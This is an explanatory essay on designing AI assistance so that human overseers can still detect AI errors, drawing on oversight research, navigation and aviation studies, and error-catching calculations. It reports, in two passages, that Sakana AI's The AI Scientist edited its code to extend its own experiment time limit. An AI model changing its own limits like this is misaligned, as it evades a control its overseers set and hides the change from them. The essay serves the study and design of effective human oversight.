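# Designing AI assistance that keeps human overseers able to catch AI errors

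## What human overseers need to know for themselves

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or does, with the power to reject its output, correct it or stop the system. A radiologist who reviews the bleeds that an AI tool has marked on a head scan is an overseer. So is a programmer who reads the code changes that an AI agent proposes. An agent is a system that plans the steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. People increasingly do this checking with AI help, such as a written summary of the scan or a second model's comments on the code, but some kinds of help make them worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

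### Monitoring and stepping in

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. They point out that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough control to do it. They treat monitoring as signal detection, the psychologist's term for picking out a signal from background noise. The overseer looks for cues and steps in once they add up to enough evidence. Cues include outputs that break a rule of the field or disagree with a sound outside benchmark. Monitoring fails if a cue never reaches the overseer, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads it.

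AI agents make this harder. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Oversight then becomes some mix of approval at set checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted checking. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that timely intervention depends on knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over how it behaves. An overseer who can pause an agent therefore still needs to know what it has done and when to pause it.

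In a case from 2024, Sakana AI's system The AI Scientist was running research projects from idea to write-up, and users could limit how long an experiment took. When experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of trying to make the experiment faster, as it should have. Someone who read only the finished result would have had little reason to object. To spot the problem, an overseer had to know about the time limit and look at the edited code.

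### Why reading the output is not enough

Much simpler outputs have the same property. The sentence "no bleed on this scan" reads the same whether the AI is right or wrong, so a radiologist who studies only the sentence will never find the error in it. She has to set it beside something that came from elsewhere. That could be the scan, or her own knowledge that a patient with these symptoms after a fall probably does have a bleed. (In practice she needs some of both, since a scan is evidence only to someone who can read scans.)

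A careful reader can catch some errors using only the report, such as a contradiction or a total that does not match the items above it. But checking the total still requires the reader to know arithmetic, and these checks won't catch a wrong answer supported by a coherent argument.

Gaube and colleagues count valid confidence estimates among the cues that overseers can use. A low confidence score from the AI is a good reason to look closely, but the overseer still needs something to look at. Someone must also have checked that the scores are valid by comparing the system's past scores with the true answers. Asking the AI to explain itself may help less than it seems to, since a system that misread a scan can also explain its misreading. A second AI helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

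The overseer brings to the comparison an independent world model, which is their own understanding of a situation, good enough to predict what should be true without asking the AI under review. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best one. Such a model is useful to an overseer for its predictions. A loan officer who knows that roofers earn little in winter expects a roofer's income to dip then, and will question an AI summary that shows it as steady.

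"Independent" here means independent at the moment of checking. The loan officer may have learned about roofers from a colleague, a book or another AI system. But an understanding that comes entirely from the AI's own summary of the application is not independent, however complete it feels, because it will include any errors in the summary.

### Directions and maps

AI help can add to an overseer's understanding or replace it, depending largely on the form of the help. Directive output gives the overseer a conclusion or a next step, such as a verdict, a recommendation, or an instruction to turn. Map-like output shows the situation (the evidence, options, layout, and current state) and leaves the conclusion to the overseer.

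A satnav can give directive assistance, such as "Turn left in 200 metres", or map-like assistance, such as a map with the route drawn on it. If the satnav has picked the wrong one of two streets with the same name, a driver who hears only the instruction turns left, but one who looks at the map may notice that the route ends on the wrong side of the river.

The route line on the map is itself a recommendation, but the map still counts as map-like because the driver can judge the line by the streets around it. Much AI output in oversight also mixes information with recommendation. "Reject this payment" is plainly directive. A list of the account's last fifty payments is map-like, but if the AI highlights one in red, it points the overseer towards a conclusion.

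Psychologists who study wayfinding distinguish route knowledge from survey knowledge. Route knowledge is memory of a sequence of places and turns, such as left at the church, then right at the school. Survey knowledge covers the overall layout, including directions and distances between places that the person has never travelled between. A cognitive map is a person's mental representation of how places relate to each other, and it helps them find detours and new routes. Kim and Bock (2020), in *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*, use "cognitive map" for the form that survey knowledge takes in the mind.

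The difference between the two kinds of knowledge matters when a road is blocked. On an ordinary day, a driver who knows only the turns arrives at the same time as one who knows the town. But if roadworks close a street along the way, only the driver who knows the town can work out another route.

A language model trained to give directions in Manhattan failed in a similar way. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers from Harvard and MIT found that its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, although it had learned no coherent map of the streets. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed.

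People in experiments do better than that, though their mental maps are far from perfect. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let volunteers walk through a virtual hedge maze containing eight objects for ten minutes, then asked them to walk from one object to another by the shortest route. On 40% of the trials, a barrier blocked one of the shortest paths. The volunteers still reached the right place on about 60% of those trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. Nine in ten of the successful detours followed a path that the volunteer had not taken while exploring, so memory of routes alone could not have produced them.

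Participants probably did not rely on exact survey knowledge to take the detours either. In an earlier experiment in the same maze, half the participants did little better than chance when asked to walk straight towards a target. Chrastil and Warren conclude that people mostly learn which paths connect, along with rough local distances, and that this is enough for a detour. Other work also suggests caution about how good people's mental maps are. In 1946, Edward Tolman and colleagues blocked a corridor that rats had learned to follow, and the rats chose the new corridor that led most directly to the food. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, ran a version with people and did not find the same shortcut-taking.

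The maze results are mildly encouraging for oversight. They suggest that, at least for streets, knowing how the main pieces connect can be enough to get around a blockage. If overseers had to know everything the AI knows, nobody could do the job as AI systems improve.

People may also pick up some of the layout while they learn the turns. Kim and Bock walked 60 people through a virtual city ten times, tested them after each walk, and found that knowledge of the route and knowledge of the layout grew together from the start. Psychologists had long thought that route knowledge had to come first. Whether a person who follows instructions also learns the layout is therefore an open question that should be tested by experiment.

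### Counting the errors people catch

An overseer's blocked road is a case in which the AI is wrong. While the AI is right, an overseer who understands the situation and one who approves everything look alike, and a measure of oversight has to separate the cases accordingly. The error-catching rate is the share of the AI's wrong cases in which the person nevertheless judges correctly. Its counterpart is the person's accuracy when the AI is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write the two as conditional probabilities. With H = 1 for a correct human judgement and A = 1 for a correct AI answer:

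- error-catching rate: q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0)
- accuracy when the AI is right: q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1)

If the AI is right on a share p of all cases, the person's total accuracy is p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀.

A total can mislead, as in this invented example where the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The last row adds a person who always copies the AI.

| | Correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct | Agrees with the AI |
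|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 68 | 12 | 80 | 76 |
| Person with AI help | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Person who copies the AI | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The AI alone, the person alone, and the person with the AI's help each get 80 of 100 cases right. But with help, the person catches only 4 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 12 alone, so the error-catching rate falls from 60% to 20%. The overall score doesn't show this drop because the person's accuracy on the 80 cases the AI gets right rises from 85% to 95%, and those 8 extra correct answers offset the 8 extra missed errors.

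As AI improves, total accuracy can hide a larger drop in people's ability to catch its errors. When the AI is right 80% of the time, each point of accuracy people gain on the cases it gets right can offset a loss of four points on the cases it gets wrong. When it is right 95% of the time, each point can offset a loss of nineteen. Shi and colleagues point out that total accuracy can even rise while the error-catching rate falls. In their experiment, one kind of help cut people's accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong from 36.7% to 20.6%.

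The error-catching rate can also mislead on its own. A person who rejects every answer catches all 20 errors but also throws out 80 good answers. When a question has more than two possible answers, an overseer may correctly sense that the AI is wrong without being able to give the right answer, and a score based on final answers doesn't count that.

In the example, giving a person the final say leaves the score at the AI's 80, whether or not the person has help, because their corrections and mistaken overrides cancel out. But the unaided judgements contain more useful information. A perfect referee, who picked the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, would reach 92 using the unaided person's answers and the AI's, but only 84 if the person had help. Real referees are far from perfect, so these figures are upper limits.

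Researchers usually call this loss over-reliance and define it in several ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define it as accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the person with AI help over-relies in 16 cases, although the same person working alone would have got 8 wrong anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the term only to people who were right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Experimenters can observe this switch only if they collect a judgement before showing the advice.

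The most useful definition for comparing kinds of help lies between these. Over-reliance then means doing worse with the AI's help than without it on cases where the AI is wrong, which here is a net loss of 8 cases. Simple agreement with the AI does not measure over-reliance in any of these senses, as Raees and Papangelis also argue. In the table, agreement rises from 76 to 92, but half of the 16 extra agreements are with AI errors.

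### The legal duty and three ways to meet it

The EU AI Act makes this kind of oversight a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes detecting anomalies, staying aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output) and overriding or stopping the system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists the start of the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Having a person present does not ensure detection, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

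There are three broad views on how AI should assist human overseers. The first is that the AI should give the answer, and developers should focus on making that answer as good as possible. The second is that the AI should show overseers the situation and let them draw the conclusion. The third is that people should judge before they see the AI's answer, or without seeing it at all. One way to do this is a judge-first procedure, in which the person records a judgement and then sees the AI's. Another is routing, in which an organisation collects human and AI judgements separately and chooses between them case by case, usually by the AI's confidence.

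The main disagreement is over how much an overseer's own judgement is still worth. If the AI is right far more often than the person, most departures from its answer will be mistakes, which is a reason to give the overseer the answer. Showing the situation instead helps only if overseers use what they see to think for themselves rather than to guess the AI's answer. It also depends on whether the AI might leave out something important. Having overseers judge first takes their time on every case, including the many that the AI would have got right. The choice among all three also depends on how years of working with AI affect people's skill, a question on which researchers have looked for evidence even in brain scans of taxi drivers.

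## The case for giving overseers direct answers

The main argument for giving overseers direct answers is that an overseer who overrules a more accurate AI whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no case will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of such cases, a person is right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree in 110 of every 400 cases, and the AI will be right in 95 of those disagreements.

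AI systems already have a lead like this on some oversight tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared people recruited online with an AI fact-checker that could search the web. Both checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI agreed with the labels of specially trained raters 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for the individual participants and 80.6% for their majority votes. The fact-checker ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the AI's lead is probably wider today. Across the whole set, even people who had the AI's help did not beat the AI working alone.

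Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups different kinds of help on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw it with its reasoning and evidence were right 86% of the time, compared with 79.3% for people who saw only the evidence and search results and 71.3% for people with no help. So about half of the improvement came from the evidence and search results alone, and the rest came from adding the AI's verdict and reasoning.

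Supporters of direct answers could reasonably argue for giving overseers the AI's answer without an explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare AI prediction with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, but the increase came mostly on trials where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People also took much longer to respond after the most persuasive explanations.

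### What drivers gain from directions

Reading an overview takes time and attention, and a driver can spare little of either. In the early 1990s the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested an in-car navigation system called TravTek in Orlando. FHWA's *TravTek Evaluation Task C3* (1995) describes a test in which volunteers drove a camera-equipped car with an experimenter in the back seat. The researchers compared six aids: a route map on a screen and a display of the next turn, each with and without a voice, plus a paper map and a printed list of directions.

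Turn-by-turn directions worked better than aids that showed the whole route. The printed list and the display of the next turn with a voice did best overall. Drivers with the paper map navigated much worse than the rest, and the screen map without a voice was the least safe aid, although practice with the system reduced the safety differences. Since the printed list did as well as the best electronic aid, the advantage seems to come from the form of the information rather than the technology.

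Other road tests had similar results, at least against paper maps. In Lee and Cheng (2008), *Effects of using a portable navigation system and paper map*, 32 drivers reached their destinations more efficiently and drove better with phone navigation than with a paper map. *TravTek Evaluation Yoked Driver Study* (Inman, 1995), which covers a separate part of the Orlando trials, found that the TravTek system cut trip-planning time by 80%.

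The savings on the road are smaller. Eby and Kostyniuk (1999), in *An On-the-Road Comparison of In-Vehicle Navigation Assistance Systems*, sent out 360 drivers in groups of three, in similar cars and to the same destination. In each group, one driver had Ali-Scout, a device that took usual traffic into account, one had TetraStar, which ignored traffic, and one had typed turn-by-turn directions and a map of the area. Trips averaged 941 seconds with Ali-Scout, 964 with TetraStar and 1,005 with the typed directions, so the devices saved about 5%. In peak traffic, they saved 9.3% for drivers who did not know the area and 7.3% for those who did. Off-peak, they saved 1.4% for drivers who did not know the area and 3.8% for those who did.

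The number of navigation errors did not differ reliably between the three groups. Drivers got lost on only 2% of trips, but nearly all of those trips were with Ali-Scout, and the average times exclude them. The comparison is also weak evidence about directions versus maps, because all three groups had step-by-step directions. The devices' advantage probably came partly from better routes, since the researchers had picked the typed routes at random from several equally direct ones.

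Eby and Kostyniuk also found that drivers who already knew the area finished 45 seconds sooner than those who did not, about as much time as the devices saved. This advantage did not depend reliably on which aid the driver had, so knowing the streets still helped drivers who had guidance.

Directions may let some people do a task they otherwise couldn't. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 895 drivers aged 65 and over. Those who used GPS reported driving 6,923 miles in a typical year, against 5,475 for those who did not. Among people who scored in the worse half on a test of orientation, the figures were 6,388 and 4,994, although the GPS users in this group did not drive over a wider area. The mileages are people's own estimates, and the cause could run the other way, since people who drive a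 lot have more reason to use GPS. Still, the result is consistent with guidance helping less able navigators to keep driving.

### Leaving routine cases to the AI

Direct answers can also support offloading, in which the AI settles routine cases and people spend their time on the hard ones. Jain and colleagues tested a version of this by accepting the AI's verdict on 1,638 sentences and using people's unaided majority vote only on the 280 where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%, higher than either the AI or the people reached alone.

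The saving in labour is large. The unaided raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, so one person would need around 76 hours to check the whole set once and about 11 to check the 280, or somewhat longer if the hard sentences are slower to check. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data on which they measured the result, so the gain in accuracy may be a little smaller on other data. Offloading might also deprive people of the routine practice that keeps them good at the hard cases, depending on how skills fade.

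### The break-even calculation

Direct answers tend to raise people's accuracy where the AI is right and lower it where the AI is wrong. Whether they help on average depends on how often each happens. Let:

- a = the AI's accuracy, as a share of all cases
- G = the gain in human accuracy when the AI is right, in percentage points
- L = the loss in human accuracy when the AI is wrong, in percentage points

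The average change in human accuracy is a × G − (1 − a) × L, so direct answers help on average if a is greater than L ÷ (G + L).

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, AI help cut people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on cases the AI got wrong and raised it by 7.3 points on cases the AI got right. So G is 7.3 and L is 16.1, and the break-even AI accuracy is 16.1 ÷ (7.3 + 16.1), or about 69%. The AI was right only 65.3% of the time, and people's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the gain would be 0.95 × 7.3 = 6.9 points and the loss 0.05 × 16.1 = 0.8 points, for a net gain of about 6 points.

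The help in that case offered three candidate answers with short reasons, which is less directive than a single verdict. The table adds two other kinds of help. In one, also from Shi and colleagues, the AI split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers for the person to review. The other is the verdict with reasons and evidence from Jain and colleagues. Its L is estimated from people's overall accuracy of 69.8% with that help. The last column counts each missed error ten times.

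| Kind of help | G | L | Break-even AI accuracy | Net gain at 95% | Net gain at 95%, missed errors × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | 7.3 | 16.1 | 69% | +6.1 | −1.1 |
| Smaller questions, mostly pre-filled (Shi and colleagues) | 11.5 | 14.4 | 56% | +10.2 | +3.7 |
| Verdict with reasons and evidence (Jain and colleagues) | 14.7 | about 16.5 | about 53% | about +13 | about +6 |

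All the figures for 95% assume that G and L stay fixed as the AI improves, and they probably don't. The researchers measured them on questions where the AI was right only 60 to 65% of the time. People may rely more on an AI that is right more often, which would raise L. But L has a ceiling, because help cannot make people miss more errors than they would have caught alone. In the first row that ceiling is 36.7 points. If L reached it while G stayed the same, the net gain at 95% would still be about 5 points.

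A fall in G would do more damage, and it can happen as people get better at the task. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after they had gained practice, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, then made them less accurate than they were without help.

The baseline for this comparison is also no help at all. An organisation choosing between a verdict and a display of the evidence would need G and L measured between those two options. In the data from Jain and colleagues, when the AI is right, the verdict with reasons beats no help by 14.7 points but evidence alone by only 6.7.

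### When a missed error costs more

The obvious objection is that oversight exists for the cases where the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, an organisation could have used its answer without an overseer. Much of G is just people making fewer mistaken corrections, while L is a loss in catching the AI's errors, which is the overseer's job. The comparison with drivers fails for the same reason. A driver wants to arrive, and a satnav that is nearly always right is good enough for that, but a radiologist reviewing an AI's scan reports is there to find the bleed it missed.

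A missed error may also do far more harm than a lost correct answer. If a radiologist wrongly overrules an AI's correct report of no bleed, the patient may have an unnecessary second scan, but if the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees, the patient may die. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a lost correct answer, direct answers help on balance only when a × G is greater than k × (1 − a) × L.

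If k = 10 and the AI is right 95% of the time, with G at 7.3 and L at 16.1, the gain is still 6.9 points, but the weighted loss is now 10 × 0.8, or about 8 points. The net loss is about 1 point. Over 10,000 cases, people would give roughly 690 more correct answers where the AI is right and miss 80 more of its errors. Because each missed error counts ten times as much as a correct answer gained, the 80 would outweigh the 690.

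This kind of help stops being a net benefit when k rises above about 9. For the other two kinds in the table, the thresholds are about 15 and 17, so both are still a net benefit at k = 10. The result also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time and G and L stay the same, even the three candidate answers are a net benefit until a missed error is about 45 times as bad as a lost correct answer. A supporter of direct answers can therefore argue that the best response to serious errors is to build a more accurate AI.

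Another response is to send the risky cases to people and give direct answers only on the rest. This works best when the stakes are known in advance. A bank knows the size of a payment before anyone reviews it, and a software company can tell whether an agent's next action would delete data. The approach works less well if the organisation relies on the AI's confidence to find the risky cases, because people then don't review the errors it makes with high confidence. In the test by Jain and colleagues, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked because the AI's confidence was high.

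A second AI could cheaply check all of those cases, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of people and a model. (Zero would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean that both always failed on the same questions.) A perfect referee, who always picked the correct answer if either one was correct, would have been right on 74.9% of the questions when choosing between the two models, and on 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between a model and unaided people. A second AI is therefore a useful safeguard, though on these tasks a weaker one than a person who had not seen the AI's answer.

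The calculation also needs a measured value for a. Jain and colleagues could report that their AI was right 87.7% of the time only because three trained raters had judged every sentence without the AI's help. They expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. An organisation that gives all its staff direct answers still needs some people who can work out the right answer themselves, if only to check whether its AI is above the break-even point.

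## The case for showing overseers the situation instead of the answer

A bank employee who approves a payment because an AI recommends it may know nothing about the account, so she is unlikely to notice if the AI is wrong. Supporters of map-like output would have the AI show her the account's last fifty payments instead. She then has to work out whether the new payment fits, and a £9,000 transfer to a stranger stands out among supermarket bills even if the AI saw nothing wrong with it.

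They also expect her to learn from the work. After a few weeks of reading payment histories, she should know what an ordinary month looks like for a small shop or a pensioner and can use that knowledge on later cases. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, similarly warns that automation that reduces people's active involvement may harm their understanding of important information and slow their response in an emergency.

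Both benefits depend on the employee interpreting what she sees. If she glances at the list and clicks "approve", she won't spot the odd payment or learn anything. Some of the best evidence on learning comes from experiments with maps and turn-by-turn instructions, but the idea is older and comes largely from aviation and process control (running plants such as refineries and power stations).

### Status and command displays

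*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, traces the concern to "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and flight decks. Most of the time, operators of a highly automated system don't control it themselves, and when something goes wrong, they have to take over without a clear idea of what the system has been doing. In 1985, the pilot of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet.

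Ice causes a similar problem. It changes how an aircraft handles, but an autopilot can hide the change from the pilots, and Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) write that this has contributed to many accidents and incidents. They were developing a system to detect ice from its effects on the aircraft's flight. Of the 386 airline pilots who answered their survey, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, which works poorly for parts they often cannot see, such as the tail.

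A system that detects ice on an aircraft can use a status display or a command display. A status display shows where the ice is and leaves the pilots to decide how to respond. A command display recommends a response, so the pilots don't have to work it out from the diagnosis. The difference matters because the right response depends on where the ice is. If the wings stall (lose lift), the pilot has to lower the nose, but if the tailplane stalls, the pilot usually has to pull the nose up.

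Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two displays. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, one had a command display and one had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The displays gave correct information 70% of the time.

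Accurate information on either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made both groups perform worse than the pilots who had no aid. The drop was particularly large with command displays and when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

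Bragg and colleagues report stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% with an accurate aid and 89% with an inaccurate one. By the break-even calculation used earlier for direct answers, an aid with these effects has to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. An aid that is right 70% of the time would raise the stall rate from 30% to about 39%.

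The experiment therefore supports status displays over command displays, but it does not show that status displays are safe. One likely reason is that these status displays also gave a conclusion. A pilot who read that ice was on the tail could not look at the tail to check. Shaking in the airframe or controls provided some independent evidence, but pilots had to notice it and know what it meant.

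The same problem can arise in AI oversight. A label such as "low-risk change" is a status display in the sense that it describes the state of a piece of code, but it gives a programmer little more to check than "approve" does. To judge the change herself, she needs to see which lines the AI altered and what the program now does differently.

Interpreting a display also takes time, which a pilot may not have. Bragg and colleagues suggest that command displays may be preferable when pilots must respond at once, even if some of the commands are wrong. They favour status displays when pilots have more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These recommendations conflict for a stall close to the ground, which is both urgent and dangerous. Much AI oversight is easier because a loan application or a code change can wait while someone reads it. Overseers can usually pause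 even an AI agent that is about to delete a database.

In a follow-up experiment, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each. Half knew only how reliable the decision aid was overall, while the other half also saw continually updated ratings of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. The situation shown to overseers should therefore include how well the AI is performing on the current case.

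### What a suggested route does to a map

A display can also show the situation and a recommendation together, like a satnav map with a route drawn on it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested the effect of adding the recommendation in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 flying hours on commercial aircraft, to reroute flights around bad weather on a computer map.

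All the pilots had the same maps and weather data. They could sketch a route by clicking on points, and the computer calculated the route's fuel use and flight time. Ten pilots had only these tools. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the remaining ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, but they could still sketch their own or ask for others.

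On one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers knew the computer's suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. This is an example of brittleness, or failure in situations the designers did not anticipate. According to Smith, McCoy and Layton's *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997), the usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop" to make the final decision.

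The safeguard worked only some of the time. Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the suggestion, four chose the poor route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who could only sketch. With groups this small, the gap between four and one could easily be due to chance. The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative.

One pilot compared the computer's suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a route to the west, rejected it because of turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, and accepted the computer's route. When the researchers talked to him afterwards, he said he preferred the western route after all.

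He had not accepted the suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten pilots in his group worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Layton and colleagues found that several of them rejected the western route on a single criterion and then fell back on the suggestion. They showed no sign of questioning the forecast around the suggested route. So an early recommendation can affect a decision even when people look at the alternatives afterward.

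On a simpler flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, the computer's help did narrow the pilots' search for a route. A line of storms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took the one it offered, which passed fairly close to the storms. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, two chose that one and six stayed farther north. Four of the ten also sketched a route to the south before deciding, which none of the other 20 did. These differences were too large to put down to chance.

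Neither northern route was a mistake, but pilots checked a route less closely when they had not drawn it themselves. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg in turn, so they zoomed in on the point where the aircraft would pass the storms, saw how close it would come, and considered what would happen if the storms moved. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

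Sketching also had drawbacks. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the other 20 went north. Three of the sketchers had never opened the map of the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route needed.

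Some pilots also misread the displays. A few planned the start of a flight around the forecast weather, apparently mistaking it for current conditions, and several did not know how to read the wind charts. If airline pilots with thousands of hours of experience have trouble with a weather display, a newly hired content reviewer may learn little from a page of raw system logs.

Better design can solve part of this problem. Layton and colleagues recommend showing fewer kinds of data, combining those relevant to the same goal, and alerting people to critical information they might miss. An alert about a headwind informs the pilot but still leaves them to choose the route. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions*, a web experiment with 230 pilots, found that they made better decisions with graphical displays of icing than with the existing text reports. Displays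 that included a vertical view of the ice helped more. Even with clearer charts and alerts, pilots still need to know what ice does to an aircraft.

### Showing what must be true

Designers cannot write an alert for a fault they have not thought of. In 1992, the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out an approach to this problem for process control, which they called ecological interface design. It shows operators the constraints a system has to obey, such as physical laws and safety limits, along with the system's current state. A fault then appears as a broken constraint, even if nobody predicted it.

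A tank that receives 10 litres of water a minute and releases 6 should gain 4 litres a minute. If it springs a leak of 3 litres a minute, it gains only 1. On an ordinary control panel, the inflow, outflow and water level may all stay within their normal ranges, so no alarm sounds. An ecological display would show the inflow, outflow and rate of change together, so the operator can see that they do not add up. The cause could be a leak or a faulty meter, but she knows that something is wrong and where to start looking.

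Some AI work has constraints of this kind. An account's closing balance must equal its opening balance plus money in, minus money out. An AI agent has permission to change certain files and a fixed amount of time to run. Sakana AI's research system tried to extend its own time limit. A display of the original limit beside the current one would have exposed any change, even if the designers hadn't expected the system to attempt one.

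The approach has two limits. An error that breaks no constraint stays hidden, as when an AI pays the right amount to the wrong person and the accounts still balance. Designers also have to know the constraints, which is easier for a water tank than for a written report, because no conservation law determines whether a summary treats its source fairly.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

For judgements like that, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in 2023. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. An AI that helps a radiologist with a head scan might point out a bright area that could be blood and the features that suggest a harmless calcium deposit, leaving the radiologist to weigh the two.

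Showing an overseer the evidence on both sides differs from asking an AI to explain its verdict. An explanation normally gives the reasons for the answer the AI chose, but an overseer checking for errors needs the reasons against it. The AI still selects the evidence on both sides, so it could mislead her by leaving something out.

A simpler option is to show the sources and no verdict. Suppose an AI writes in a briefing that an expert says wind turbines may never generate as much energy as it took to build them. A second AI checks the sentence against its source and wrongly approves it. The source passage is about poorly placed turbines, and it also states that a turbine on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. The example is invented, but the passage comes from the material that Warren and colleagues used. The table gives three ways to present the check to an overseer.

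| Format | What the overseer sees | How she could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Supported by the source." | Only from what she already knows about wind power |
| Verdict with reasons | "Supported by the source, which states that turbines may never repay the energy used to build them." | From what she knows, or by going to find the source |
| Sources only | The passage about poorly placed turbines and good sites | By comparing the passage with the sentence in the briefing |

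The reasons make the verdict more convincing without making the error easier to find, because they leave out the same condition that the briefing left out. If the overseer has the passage in front of her, she doesn't need to know anything about energy. She only has to read it carefully and notice that the briefing generalizes a statement about badly placed turbines to all turbines.

She could still miss it if she skims, and the format also depends on the AI finding the right source. In Warren and colleagues' material, the misleading version of the claim came from an internet meme that cut the quotation short. If the AI had retrieved only the meme, the overseer would have seen a source that seemed to support the briefing.

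Many AI products give a verdict, reasons and sources together, but people read less of the evidence once they have the reasons. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people recruited online to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's confidence in it, and could click to open two evidence documents for each claim. When the AI gave no reasons, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% when it explained either its verdict or its level of certainty.

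The extra reading did not clearly help people reject wrong verdicts. They accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts when it gave no reasons, 39% when it gave reasons for the verdict and 32% when it explained its uncertainty, but these differences could be due to chance. This result weakens the view that showing people evidence is enough. It weakens the proposal to remove the verdict less, since everyone in this experiment saw one.

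In an early trial of the experiment, the researchers asked volunteers to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. After three sessions, they noticed that people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanations. To make people pay more attention to the AI, they changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Three sessions prove little, but an organisation could try the reverse and ask its overseers "Is this claim true?" instead of "Do you accept the AI's verdict?"

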